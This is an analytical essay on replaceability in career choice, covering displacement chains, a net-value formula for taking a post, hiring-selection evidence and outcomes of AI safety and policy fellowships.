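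Replaceability was one of four reasons MacAskill gave. Sophie's donations could also pay for two charity workers, go to the best charities instead of the one that happened to offer her a job, and move to another cause if she changed her mind. MacAskill guessed, conservatively, that a typical graduate could fund two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective, and that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would happen anyway. Donating would therefore do 40 times as much good (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). Replaceability contributes only a factor of two, so donating would still do 20 times as much good if nobody could have replaced the graduate, mostly because of the choice of charity.

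According to a footnote, replacement can be considerably more complex than in the example. The example leaves out what the runner-up does after losing the job to Sophie, and what the people she funds would have done without her money. Both omissions favour earning to give. Suppose that anyone qualified for this work would save five lives a week in their next best job. Sophie the doctor then adds six lives a week, one because she saves one more than the runner-up would have, and five from the runner-up's other work. Sophie the donor adds eight, because two new workers each save nine lives instead of five. Without these corrections, the donor would have added 18 and the doctor one. The donor can still choose a better charity, but replaceability no longer adds much to the case for donating.

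### The displacement chain

Todd had already criticised the Simple Analysis for stopping at the first replacement. He called the further replacements the Iteration Effect and proposed a Sophisticated Analysis that considers the effect of every step.

Suppose the analyst produces 100 units of value in a post where the runner-up would have produced 80. The runner-up moves to a second post and produces 60 there, displacing someone who would have produced 45. That third person takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty and produces 30. The total gain is (100 − 80) + (60 − 45) + 30 = 65. The Simple Analysis would have given 20, and counting everything the analyst produces would have given 100.

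A chain ends when somebody takes a post that would have stayed empty or leaves for work unrelated to the problem. In practice nobody can trace it that far, because even the employer seldom knows where its second choice went, let alone who lost a job as a result. But a candidate can combine everything after the first post into one number, the net good that results from the runner-up working elsewhere. In this example, it is 60 − 45 + 30 = 45.

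The chain of replacements matters most when the people in it want the same things. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* criticises "single-player thinking", which treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Its example is a research institute that is $100,000 short. A donor who fills the gap achieves something even if others would eventually have filled it, because those others can spend their $100,000 on something else and the institute's leaders spend less time raising funds. In the same way, a candidate who takes a job that another member of the movement wanted frees that person to do something else. 80,000 Hours therefore advises members to consider how best to distribute the available people over the available jobs, instead of each looking for a job that nobody else would do.

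### Comparing oneself with the next person to be hired

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to avoid some of these estimates. In rough draft notes (Christiano 2013), he asked people choosing between direct work and earning to give to imagine the person who would join the project if it paid slightly more. He then asked them to consider whether their comparative advantage over that person is in the work or in earning money. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by choosing it, even if others are better at it.

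In Christiano's model, a person works on a project and creates value V. They could leave for a job that pays a salary S and use the money to hire Alice, who would create value V'. Alice earns S' in her current job and wants about the same to switch. Leaving is better only if V' ÷ S' is greater than V ÷ S, meaning that a dollar of salary buys more value from Alice than from the person.

Suppose the person creates 100 units a year and could earn $200,000, while Alice would create 60 and wants $100,000. The salary pays for two people like Alice, who together create 120, so the person should leave. If Alice wants $150,000, the same money pays for one and a third people like her, who create 80, and the person should stay.

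Christiano thought effective altruists undervalued direct work. Supporters of earning to give pointed out that a talented young person might earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, far more than it costs to employ several researchers. Christiano asked why equally talented researchers would work for so much less. Either such incomes are harder to get than they look, or these researchers accept low pay because they love research, and more money would not easily attract others like them. Someone who cares about a project also works harder in ways that no manager can monitor, and it is hard to pay people to care. In favor of earning to give, most skills are more likely to be useful to some paying employer than to the one project a person thinks most important.

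The notes also point out that a candidate who is two-thirds as productive as another can be worth much less than two-thirds as much, because both take up a manager's time. Suppose a strong candidate produces 100 units of value and a weaker one 67, and the manager could produce 30 in the time it takes to manage either. The strong candidate is then worth 70 and the weaker one 37, about half as much. If managers are scarce, this makes the relative gap between the candidate and the runner-up wider than their output alone would suggest.

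Christiano used the same hypothetical hire to define the two kinds of shortage. An organisation is funding-constrained if the next person it would hire has a comparative advantage in its work, because a donation would then pay for good labour. It is talent-constrained if that person lacks that advantage, because the organisation would have to accept a poor substitute or pay a very high wage.

### How many jobs one more worker creates

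An economist would look at the whole labour market instead of one post. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), by Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, asked how many extra jobs of a given type result, on average, when one more person looks for that work. In the standard model of supply and demand, the answer is between zero and one.

When one more person is willing to do the work at the going wage, there is one worker too many. The wage falls very slightly, which leads employers to hire a little more and some workers to go elsewhere. These two responses together make room for the newcomer. If employers create three jobs for every worker who leaves, three-quarters of the newcomer's place is new and the newcomer has pushed out a quarter of a person. The general formula is:

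Extra jobs = e_d ÷ (e_d + e_s)

Here e_d and e_s are the elasticities of demand and supply. When the wage falls by 1%, employers increase hiring by e_d percent, and e_s percent of workers leave the field. If the two are equal, one more worker creates half a job.

The fraction is an average, since one person's arrival usually changes no employer's plans. A fall in the wage from $15.01 to $15.00 will usually have no effect, but occasionally it will lead an employer to hire someone. If 1,000 extra workers would lead to 500 extra jobs, each worker adds half a job on average.

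The fraction of a job that one extra worker creates varies widely between occupations. 80,000 Hours put it close to zero for barristers in Britain and for medical students, because the number of training places is more or less fixed. In banking and consultancy it is probably below a half, since people there can easily move to other industries. Charity workers strongly prefer their field and leave it less readily when pay falls, so an extra one might create between half a job and a whole one. Measured elasticities don't narrow this down much. Studies of how nurses respond to pay at a single hospital have found supply elasticities from 0.1 to 3.8. If such figures held for a whole field and the demand elasticity were 1, one more worker would create from 0.9 to 0.2 of a job.

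The model does not describe some employers. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires everyone it finds who is good enough. A person who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so its staff grows by one. 80,000 Hours thought GiveWell hired in much the same way. In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Christiano replied that somebody has to decide what "good enough" means. He argued that employers will raise the standard as the number of able people in the field grows, so the effect of one more person should move closer to the ordinary prediction over time. In another comment, Todd estimated the effect at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

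The model's weak point for AI policy is its assumption that extra applicants lower wages, which creates new jobs. Non-profits often set salaries by custom, and governments set them by law. If pay does not fall, an extra applicant may only increase competition for existing jobs, as 80,000 Hours described for garment workers on a binding minimum wage. A ministry also cannot add posts for good applicants if the legislature has fixed its headcount. The case for urging hundreds of people into government therefore has to be that they would do better work than whoever now gets the jobs. The model cannot support that claim, because it assumes that all workers are about equally skilled.

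### The retreat of 2015

By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought that people were using replaceability to reach two bad conclusions. Because someone else would otherwise do the job, some people concluded that taking a harmful job did no harm, and others that there was little point in working for an excellent charity. In the article with the surgeon example, 80,000 Hours rejected both conclusions in most circumstances and gave three reasons why a candidate might matter more than the Simple Analysis implies. The employer may not find anyone else at that salary. Its top candidate may be much better than the next. And if someone else would have taken the job, that person is now free to work at another useful organisation.

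Todd, who wrote the article, admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view in its early days, suggesting that people need only compare themselves with whoever would otherwise get the job, and that their direct impact was typically close to zero. It had also used the argument to partly defend potentially harmful jobs, and had been slow to correct the misunderstanding after noticing it. Todd feared that this had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself, and apologised.

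80,000 Hours still counted replaceability in favour of earning to give, because someone who donates 30% of their income is very unlikely to be replaced by another person who would. But it now called this a weaker reason than, for example, the freedom to move donations to whatever cause is most pressing. It advised candidates to ask the employer what it would do without them, or to focus on things they could judge more easily, such as how well they fit the job.

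Five years later, in the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd expressed the correction as a "replaceability factor", a person's true impact divided by the impact they seem to have. A doctor who appears to save 100 lives but raises the number saved by only ten has a factor of 10%. The factor depends on how much less an additional worker achieves than the average one, the elasticities, differences in ability that pay does not reflect, and what displaced people do next. Todd guessed that supply and demand alone halve a person's apparent impact on average, an estimate Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd did not give replaceability more attention, because it is hard to work out in a particular case and other uncertainties about a career are usually much larger than 50%.

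### A formula for one hire

The considerations above fit into a short formula. It needs five quantities, all measured over the same period:

- V1 is the value the candidate would produce in the post.
- V2 is the value the runner-up would produce in the same post.
- q is the chance that the employer would fill the post without the candidate.
- s is the value of what the runner-up would do elsewhere.
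- a is the value of the candidate's next best option.

If the candidate takes the post, the two people together produce V1 + s. If the candidate declines, the candidate produces a. With probability q, the runner-up then takes the post and produces V2. Otherwise the post stays empty and the runner-up produces s elsewhere. The expected total is a + qV2 + (1 − q)s. Subtracting this from V1 + s gives:

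Net value of taking the post = V1 − qV2 + qs − a

In an invented example, the candidate would produce 100 units of value in the post and 50 elsewhere. The runner-up would produce 80 in the post and 40 elsewhere, and the employer has a 90% chance of filling the post without the candidate. The net value is 100 − 72 + 36 − 50 = 14, so the candidate should take the job. If the chance of filling the post is only 20%, the net value rises to 100 − 16 + 8 − 50 = 42. If the chance stays at 90% but the runner-up would produce only 5 elsewhere, the net value falls to 100 − 72 + 4.5 − 50 = −17.5, and the candidate would do more good by leaving the job to the runner-up.

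The difference between 14 and −17.5 comes entirely from what happens to the runner-up. With the other numbers unchanged, taking the job is worthwhile only if the runner-up would produce more than about 24 elsewhere. Todd pointed out that people who lose a job can usually still earn to give, so s is seldom zero.

The formula can be rewritten as V1 − a − q(V2 − s). The candidate loses credit only for the extra good that the runner-up would have done in this post compared with elsewhere. If the runner-up would do just as well elsewhere, q drops out, and the number of other people who could have done the job doesn't matter. If the runner-up would do better elsewhere, being replaceable increases the hire's estimated value. Todd similarly argued in 2020 that either nobody else would have done the job, and the candidate adds all of its results, or somebody would have, and that person is now available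 for other work.

The first example has a replaceability factor of 0.64, since 64 of the 100 units remain before subtracting the candidate's next best option. In the third example the factor is about 0.33. This correction hardly matters if the job would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, but with V1 at 100 and a at 50, it can determine which option does more good. Candidates choosing between two jobs in the same field are often in that position.

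When the employer is certain to fill the post, q is 1 and the formula becomes (V1 − V2) − (a − s). The candidate should take the job if their lead over the runner-up is larger in that job than in what each would otherwise do. Suppose one person would produce 100 in a research post and 60 in a post dealing with Congress, while another would produce 80 and 20. Together they produce 120 if the first person takes the research post and 140 if they swap, so the formula gives (100 − 80) − (60 − 20) = −20. This formula makes the same comparison as Christiano's, but without the salaries.

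Two of the quantities are easy to get wrong. The first is q, which should count a hiring delay as a partly empty post. If the employer would need six months to replace someone who would stay for two years, q is about 0.75. The second is a, the value of the candidate's next best option, which must also be corrected for replaceability. If that option is a post somebody else would fill nearly as well, a should include only what the candidate would add there, plus whatever good would come from freeing the runner-up to work elsewhere. A candidate who corrects only one of the two jobs will overvalue the other. This mistake once made earning to give look better than it was, though someone whose replacement would donate far less can count most of the money.

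### What the four views of the shortage imply

People who disagree about the shortage of talent in AI policy would put different numbers into the formula. The table gives invented figures for a candidate who would produce 100 in the post and 50 elsewhere.

| View | q | V2 | s | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy needs many more people | 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 41 |
| Only rare skills are short, and the candidate has one | 0.3 | 40 | 30 | 47 |
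| Organisations cannot absorb more people, and the candidate is a junior | 1 | 95 | 25 | −20 |
| There is no general shortage | 1 | 95 | 45 | 0 |

Those who want many more people in government can accept a high q, because they expect the usual recruit to know little about advanced AI, which makes V2 low. If the runner-up is another well-informed member of the movement, V2 might be 80, but they also think many other useful posts are open, so s might be 70. The net value is again 41. Their case is weak only when a candidate displaces someone just as good who then can't find another useful post.

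If only rare skills are short, the result depends on whether the candidate has them. Without such a candidate, an employer that has searched for a year for someone who understands both AI models and federal agencies might leave the post empty or hire someone who can do less than half the work. That row does not apply to a candidate without the rare skill, because their V1 is much lower than 100.

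When managers are scarce, a junior who wins a place with a good supervisor takes it from another junior who would have used it almost as well. The runner-up works unsupervised and produces about a quarter as much, as in the think tank example. A candidate with a decent alternative should therefore let the runner-up have the place. An experienced manager's V1 must include the work that others can do only under supervision, so it is much larger than the value of what the manager produces alone. A new manager also raises s for everyone else, because displaced juniors can find supervision elsewhere.

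Sceptics who see no general shortage expect the runner-up to resemble the candidate both in the job and outside it. If the runner-up is 5% worse in the post and has a slightly worse alternative, it makes no difference which of them the employer picks. To conclude that taking a job achieves little, a sceptic therefore has to show both that there are many good applicants and that the unsuccessful ones would contribute little elsewhere, or at least no more than the candidate would. Applicants' accounts of repeated rejection give some reason to think that s is low, but most of these applicants do not say what they did next.

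### A researcher at GiveWell

agent18 worked out one real example. A junior researcher at GiveWell was expected to move $2.4 million in donations if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If GiveWell could have hired someone else, and the researcher was 10% better than that person, the researcher would account for only $244,000.

In the formula, the first figure corresponds to q = 0, and the second to q = 1 with V2 at about 90% of V1. The second figure is therefore based on a runner-up who is 10% worse than the hire. Strictly, if the hire is 10% better than the runner-up, the difference is smaller, at about $218,000. Both figures are based on s and a being zero. agent18 acknowledged that the example assumed no spillover effects, and asked whether that was correct.

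What the runner-up would have done otherwise matters a great deal. If they would have moved $1 million in another job, the researcher's contribution rises from $244,000 to about $1.24 million, half of the figure for an empty post. It also rises, to about $1.3 million, if GiveWell had only an even chance of filling the post (q = 0.5) and the runner-up would have moved nothing elsewhere. The tenfold gap between agent18's figures is therefore the largest that a 10% difference in ability can produce, and most real cases should fall between those figures.

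Whether the researcher should take the job also depends on a. Someone who could earn enough to donate $300,000 a year should prefer the job in the first case but not in the second, assuming that the figures are annual and that a dollar donated does as much good as a dollar moved. The second assumption overstates the job's value, because some donors would have given to good charities without GiveWell's advice.

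### When the runner-up has other priorities

So far s has been based on a single standard of good, but people in effective altruism disagree about which problems matter most. A candidate who works on AI because of its catastrophic risks may displace somebody who cares more about farm animals. That person may find an excellent job helping animals and rate their work there at 40. If the candidate thinks work on animals is worth only an eighth as much, s falls to 5 in the candidate's calculation. The net value of taking the post then falls from 14 to −17.5, even though the quality of everyone's work is unchanged.

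The discount is likely to grow along the chain. The runner-up for an AI policy post probably cares about AI, but the person the runner-up displaces may care less, and someone three or four moves away may have only the movement's average priorities, or share none of its concerns. If one member in ten puts AI first, a candidate who values nothing else should expect about a tenth of the good done at the far end of the chain to count. For jobs open to people with all sorts of priorities, such as running conferences or giving career advice, even the runner-up may have only the movement's average priorities.

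Some displaced people may also do harm by the candidate's standards. If the runner-up for an AI safety post goes to a company and speeds up the development of dangerous systems, s is negative. If s is −20 and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, the net value of taking the post is 100 − 72 − 18 − 50 = −40. Other displaced people may leave because they cannot afford to keep looking, and a candidate with savings is better able to wait.

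A person who takes a post that would have stayed empty, or who donates money that nobody else would have given, avoids most of this problem because their contribution does not depend on other people's choices. Differences in priorities therefore restore some of the advantage that earning to give lost when people began to count the displacement chain. Taken literally, the formula could imply that a candidate should take a job at a charity they care little about, to push its best applicant towards AI. But the candidate would have to mislead the employer, which would damage the trust that a small field depends on.

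80,000 Hours recommends that people who share aims consider the community's results as a whole, and treat closely linked people as one agent when dividing credit. This advice is reasonable for people who want roughly the same things, but a candidate who disagrees sharply with most of the movement cannot rely on it.

### Applying, being hired and joining the field

The formula gives the value of accepting an offer, but most people who ask whether AI policy needs them have no offer yet. The value of applying is the chance of an offer multiplied by the net value of accepting it, minus the value of the time the application takes. Applicants can decline an offer if the net value of accepting it is negative, so the worst result is wasted time for the applicant and the employer.

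Suppose an applicant has a 2% chance of getting a job that they would keep for three years, with a net value of 42 units a year. The expected value of applying is 0.02 × 126, or about 2.5 units. If applying takes 50 hours, and the applicant would otherwise produce 50 units in a 2,000-hour working year, they give up 1.25 units of other work, so applying is worthwhile. If the job's net value is only 14 units a year, the expected value falls to about 0.8 units, and applying is not worthwhile unless the employer shortens its tests. Todd encouraged doubtful candidates to apply for much the same reason, since a round of applications may take months but a job can last for years. The argument is weaker for jobs with a small net value and a long selection process.

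An offer is also evidence for the applicant, because it means the employer expects V1 to be greater than V2. Applicants estimating the value of a job they might get should therefore consider how good they would probably be if the employer had picked them over everyone else, rather than guess at their general ability. They should also consider how far to trust the employer's judgement.

An adviser deciding whether to recommend AI policy to students needs to estimate the value of adding one person to the field. Someone who joins from outside displaces another candidate, who displaces another in turn, until one more person is working in the least useful position anyone takes or somebody leaves the field. In Todd's example from medicine, a new doctor in Britain adds less than the average doctor does, because at best the country has 100,001 doctors instead of 100,000, and the others were already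 treating the most urgent patients.

The same result holds in the imaginary think tank, where a supervised junior writes four papers a year and an unsupervised one writes one. A newcomer who wins a supervised place from an equally good junior adds only one paper a year to the total. The newcomer writes four, but the displaced junior drops from four to one, so the gain is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, the same as if the newcomer had joined as an unsupervised sixth junior. The total doesn't depend on who gets supervision, so the adviser should count one paper a year for each new recruit until the think tank finds a second manager.

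Someone who moves from one think tank to another does not add to the number of people in the field. The field gains only if the move matches people to posts better. If the old employer cannot fill the vacancy, the field loses everything the person produced there, and the gain from the new job has to exceed that loss for the move to be worthwhile.

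## What is known about the runner-up

The worked examples so far have used invented figures for three things that a candidate rarely knows: how well the runner-up would have done the job, whether the employer would have left the post empty, and what the runner-up did instead. Psychologists have studied how much workers differ in performance for decades, mostly in ordinary jobs. There is much less evidence on the other two, and hardly any of it comes from AI policy.

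### The best of 100 applicants

How much better the best applicant is than the runner-up depends on how unequal ability is, according to a simple simulation in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). The simulation drew imaginary applicants at random and compared the top two, to test a point on which applicants and employers disagreed. Applicants often assume that if hundreds of people want a job, the second best must be nearly as good as the best, while employers told 80,000 Hours that losing their first choice was often a serious setback.

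Suppose 100 people apply for a job and their output in it would follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height. On average, the best of the 100 would be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the second best about 2.15. If the mean is 100 units and the standard deviation is 15, the best applicant would produce about 138 units and the runner-up about 132, so the best would produce only about 4% more than the runner-up.

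Now suppose that output is log-normally distributed, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, here with a standard deviation of 1. This distribution fits incomes better than it fits heights, because most people are near the bottom and a few are far above everyone else. The top two applicants are still 0.36 standard deviations apart, but that gap now multiplies output instead of adding to it, so the best applicant would produce about 43% more than the runner-up (e^0.36 ≈ 1.43).

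80,000 Hours found that on the log-normal curve, the gap in units of output between the best and second-best applicants grows as more people apply. A larger pool contains more people close to the top, which narrows the gap, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, which widens it by more. The best applicant's percentage lead shrinks, from about 71% with ten applicants to 43% with 100. The gap in units matters more than the percentage lead to a candidate whose other options stay the same however many people apply.

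One employer told 80,000 Hours that it could hardly choose between its many similar candidates. It was hiring ten people at once, and on the log-normal curve the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. But if the best applicant turns the job down, the employer hires the eleventh instead, who would produce less than a third as much. People hired in a group can therefore be hard to replace even when the last few choices were close, though few of them know how high they ranked.

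80,000 Hours was very unsure which curve was closer to the truth. It added that real applicants may be more alike than the simulated ones, because people who would be bad at a job rarely apply and the most talented may be looking for more senior roles.

### How unequal people's output is

In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) tested whether workers' output varies more in complex jobs. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the study found a standard deviation among applicants of 19% of the average for simple jobs such as delivering mail, 32% for jobs such as cooking, and 48% for complex jobs such as medicine.

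Output in the complex jobs did not follow a normal curve. If it was log-normal, a spread of 48% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the logarithm of output, and the best of 100 applicants would lead the runner-up by about 18%. The 43% lead is based on a much wider spread, with a standard deviation 1.3 times the average, which is more than Daniel and Todd found for scientists' citations over a whole career.

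Some studies have found greater differences. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) collected 198 samples with 633,263 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that performance follows a power law, under which a few people produce a very large share of the total. They left out people rated only by a supervisor, because supervisors often learn to spread their ratings along a bell curve. But they measured researchers by the number of articles they had published in their field's top five journals, and counted only people with at least one. We can therefore infer little from this about how ordinary applicants for a research job would compare.

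Aguinis later revised the conclusion. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, compared seven curves across 229 samples. In 75% of them, a curve with an exponential tail, which has fewer extreme performers than a power law, fit best. On a simple exponential curve, the best of 100 performers would be about 24% better than the second best.

All these figures describe what people had already produced, and some of that was luck. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) gives the example of a lottery, where winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket had the same chance. An employer can only choose between candidates using differences it can predict.

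The best evidence that some large differences are predictable comes from science. Each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is associated with 4.5% more citations later, so ten extra points are associated with about 55% more. Daniel and Todd also describe a model by Sinatra and colleagues in which a paper's citations are the product of the scientist's ability and the paper's luck. Luck explains most of the difference between single papers but largely averages out over a long career. The ability factor is spread surprisingly evenly. The top 1% of scientists have 3.1% of the total, while the top 1% of workers in jobs such as cooking produce 3.7% of output. Total citations are more unequal because they also depend on luck and on how many papers a scientist writes.

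80,000 Hours suggested that moving from the 80th percentile in one field to the 90th or 95th in another could increase someone's expected output several times. That seems too high even for science. In Daniel and Todd's figures, scientists at the 90th percentile receive only about one and a half times as many citations as those at the 80th.

### How well employers can pick the best applicant

An employer cannot see what applicants would produce, so it ranks them by scores from tests and interviews. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the logarithm of output. Applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean then average only 0.4 standard deviations above it in ability. The gap of 0.36 between the top two scores becomes an expected gap of 0.14 in ability, and the expected lead in output falls from 43% to 15% (e^0.14 = 1.15). If output follows a normal curve instead, the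 lead falls from 4% to about 2%.

With scores this unreliable, the runner-up would be the better worker about 46% of the time. Choosing the top scorer is still the employer's best option, but it is only slightly more reliable than tossing a coin between the two.

A correlation of 0.4 is fairly typical of good selection methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, reviewed how well common methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to everyone, predicted it best, with an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, 0.19 for unstructured interviews, and 0.07 for years of experience. Combinations of one to five methods averaged 0.47.

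The table shows the expected lead of the best of 100 applicants over the second best for each of these correlations. The middle column uses a standard deviation of 1 in log output, and the last column uses the 0.45 estimated above for complex jobs.

| Selection method | Correlation with performance | Lead with very unequal output | Lead in a typical complex job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 1.00 | 43% | 18% |
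| Several methods combined | 0.47 | 18% | 8% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 16% | 7% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 13% | 5% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 7% | 3% |

These figures are approximate because the correlations are with job performance, not the logarithm of output. The correlations also vary between settings. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues expected about one in ten to be below 0.18.

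Their estimates are lower than those psychologists had used since 1998. Studies usually cover only people who got the job, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this weakens the correlation. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for this. Some critics want larger corrections, according to *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of admissions tests. Using the old estimate for work samples, 0.54, would only raise the lead in the middle column from 13% to 21%.

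80,000 Hours also tested the effect of selection errors by multiplying each applicant's true productivity by a random factor, typically between 0.4 and 2.2. This shrank the gap between the top two applicants. Real employers probably make larger errors. Even if only two-thirds of the factors fell in that range, the resulting scores would still have a correlation of about 0.76 with the logarithm of output, assuming that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.

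### Evidence from an AI safety fellowship

In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS, the training programme whose interviews with employers appeared earlier, compared fellows' application data with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third, equivalent to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51.

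Each cohort in the analysis had only 55 to 67 fellows, and a formula fitted to so few people tends to look more accurate than it is. But MATS had ratings only for people it had accepted, which makes the applications look less informative than they are. No single feature predicted ratings well in all three cohorts. MATS concluded that it could at best hope to identify applicants who were unlikely to succeed. It called ranking people within the top fifth "largely guesswork", and choosing between a first choice and a runner-up is that kind of ranking.

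About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, by MATS, checked whether the main selection score predicted results on a work test designed by Anthropic. Among the 87 applicants who took the test, the correlation was 0.05, practically zero. These applicants had already passed earlier rounds, so the score might have worked better across all applicants.

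Most of the evidence on runners-up concerns technical research. For policy, MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports scores from a writing test that 82 applicants took. Mentors ranked 16 of them as people they might accept, and those 16 averaged 3.2, the same as the other 66. If the test and the mentors' rankings measured the same ability, the 16 should have scored higher. But the sample is small and there is no record of how the applicants later performed, so this doesn't show that the test was useless.

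### Whether this applies to policy work

None of these studies measured the output of policy advisers. O'Boyle and Aguinis included politicians, but measured their performance by things such as votes received, and winning votes is a different skill from judging whether a law will work. It is also much harder to say what an adviser has produced than to count articles or meals.

Performance is likely to differ widely in some policy jobs, because success requires several steps that must all go right. A slightly more reliable person will then succeed much more often. 80,000 Hours calls this "o-ring production", after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. An official who wants a safety rule adopted may have to choose a sound measure, get the technical details right, satisfy the department's lawyers and win over a minister's office. If the process has ten such steps, someone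 who gets each one right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60% of cases, while someone who gets each one right 90% of the time will succeed in about 35%.

But an official does not control most of these steps. A change of minister can end an adviser's work regardless of its quality, and many advisers have only a few chances in their careers to affect an important decision. Their records are then more like a scientist's single paper than a lifetime of papers, so advisers may differ enormously in what they achieve even if employers could have predicted little of the difference.

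Policy advisers can also do harm, which neither citations nor the log-normal curve allows for. A percentage lead is meaningless if the top candidate's advice is worth 20 units and the runner-up would persuade a ministry to adopt a rule that makes accidents more likely. An employer that fears this will care more about avoiding bad judgement than about finding the best candidate, and the MATS analysis suggests that selection is better at the former.

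The simulation also assumes that all applicants come from one pool and differ only in degree. That assumption does not fit a job that requires a rare combination of skills. If one applicant in 50 understands both AI models and the workings of Congress, a pool of 100 will contain two such people on average, but none about 13% of the time and only one about 27% of the time. The runner-up will therefore lack the combination in roughly three out of ten hiring rounds that attract at least one such person, however good the interviews are.

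It seems reasonable to guess that a junior policy researcher chosen from a large pool of similar graduates would produce 3% to 20% more than the runner-up. If the candidate would produce 100 units, the runner-up would produce about 83 to 97. The difference can be far larger if the job requires something few applicants have, but the candidate should be able to name what that is.

### Whether the post would stay empty

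Some employers told 80,000 Hours that they would rather leave a post empty than hire their second choice, but 80,000 Hours didn't say how many had done so. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* provides somewhat better evidence from fellowships. Many technical fellowships, like the governance programmes that left places empty, took fewer people than they had room for, even though acceptance rates below 3% are common.

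If a programme has empty places, an accepted person displaces nobody, and their place stays empty if they decline. A post can therefore be highly competitive even when there is a low chance that someone else would fill it. The places may be empty because too few applicants are qualified. The review's author also suspected that fellowships reject many people who could meet the standard, since a few programmes receive thousands of applications and staff have little time for each.

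The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If applicants lack basic knowledge of government, the field needs to prepare them better or attract different ones. If reviewers overlook good people, encouraging more applications would leave even less time to review each one and could make the problem worse.

The review does not give the number of empty places, and other programmes have no trouble filling theirs. MATS put its lower-ranked applicants on waiting lists so that it could quickly offer a declined place to someone else. According to agent18, Charity Entrepreneurship had three empty places in 2019 but expected to find more founders the next year than it had seed grants for. A fellowship can run again a few months later, while an empty post in a minister's office may mean that nobody reads a bill before the vote.

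### Where fellows and rejected applicants go

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay estimated that 80% of fellows stay in AI safety, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI and 62 from Talos Network. AI tools extracted the data, and Clay then judged whether each person's current job counted as AI safety. Clay warned that this was done very quickly and that the result was only a rough indication.

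According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the true figure was unlikely to be much higher than 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. Clay estimated that the profiles covered a third to a half of all alumni. If they covered half, and 80% of those people had stayed, the share for all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how many of the rest had stayed. One reader pointed out that MATS reported 446 alumni while Clay had found 218, and suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to mention the fellowship. Most of the 123 alumni who answered MATS's own survey in 2025 worked in AI safety, but satisfied and successful alumni were probably more willing to answer.

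Even an accurate figure would cover only the people who got a place. Measuring the programme's effect also requires knowing how many equally good rejected applicants entered the field. If 80% of fellows work in AI safety, the fellowship accounts for ten percentage points of that if 70% of those rejected applicants do too, and 60 points if 20% do. Clay left this question for later research and asked for help with it.

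Some people do more than one fellowship. About 11% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards, and 12% had done one before. At Talos Network, 32% had done at least one other. Repeat fellowships may be useful training, like several internships for a student, but they may also take places from people who have never had one.

The best information on rejected applicants comes from MATS, which used a special route to let 14 people into its final selection stage because of their coding test results. Mentors ranked five of them as possible fellows, but none of the 14 people who had only just qualified through the normal route. Mentors also ranked eight of another 14 people, all of whom had failed the second stage, mostly through one mentor's separate process. The groups were small, and a mentor's interest does not prove that someone will do well. Still, some of the people the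 standard process would have rejected seem to have been at least as good as some it accepted.

What rejected applicants do next depends partly on whether anyone directs them elsewhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that similar programmes select for different things, so someone rejected by one may suit another. A few applicants receive a recommendation, but the review proposed much more, such as listing other programmes in rejection emails and letting applicants who narrowly missed out go straight to an interview elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers two template letters meant to redirect applicants and help them improve. If programmes adopted such measures, displacing a runner-up would do less harm, because the runner-up would be more likely to find another useful place.

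None of these sources tracked rejected applicants into their later jobs. A fellowship with more suitable applicants than places could choose at random among those near its cut-off, then ask all of them two years later what they were doing. The answers would show what difference a place made and what the runners-up did instead.

### A displacement experiment in France

Economists have run this kind of test in an ordinary labour market. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. A normal trial would help randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest. But if the people who were helped take jobs that the others would have got, the comparison overstates the programme's benefit, because the programme has made the others worse off.

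To detect this, the researchers first assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to receive help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then chose at random which people in each area would get it. This let them compare people without help in areas where many others had it with people in areas where nobody did. Any difference must have come from competition with those who received help.

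After eight months, job seekers offered help were more likely to have a stable job. The advantage later faded, and part of it appeared to come at the expense of job seekers without help. This displacement was worst where jobs were scarce and where educated people competed mainly with one another. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

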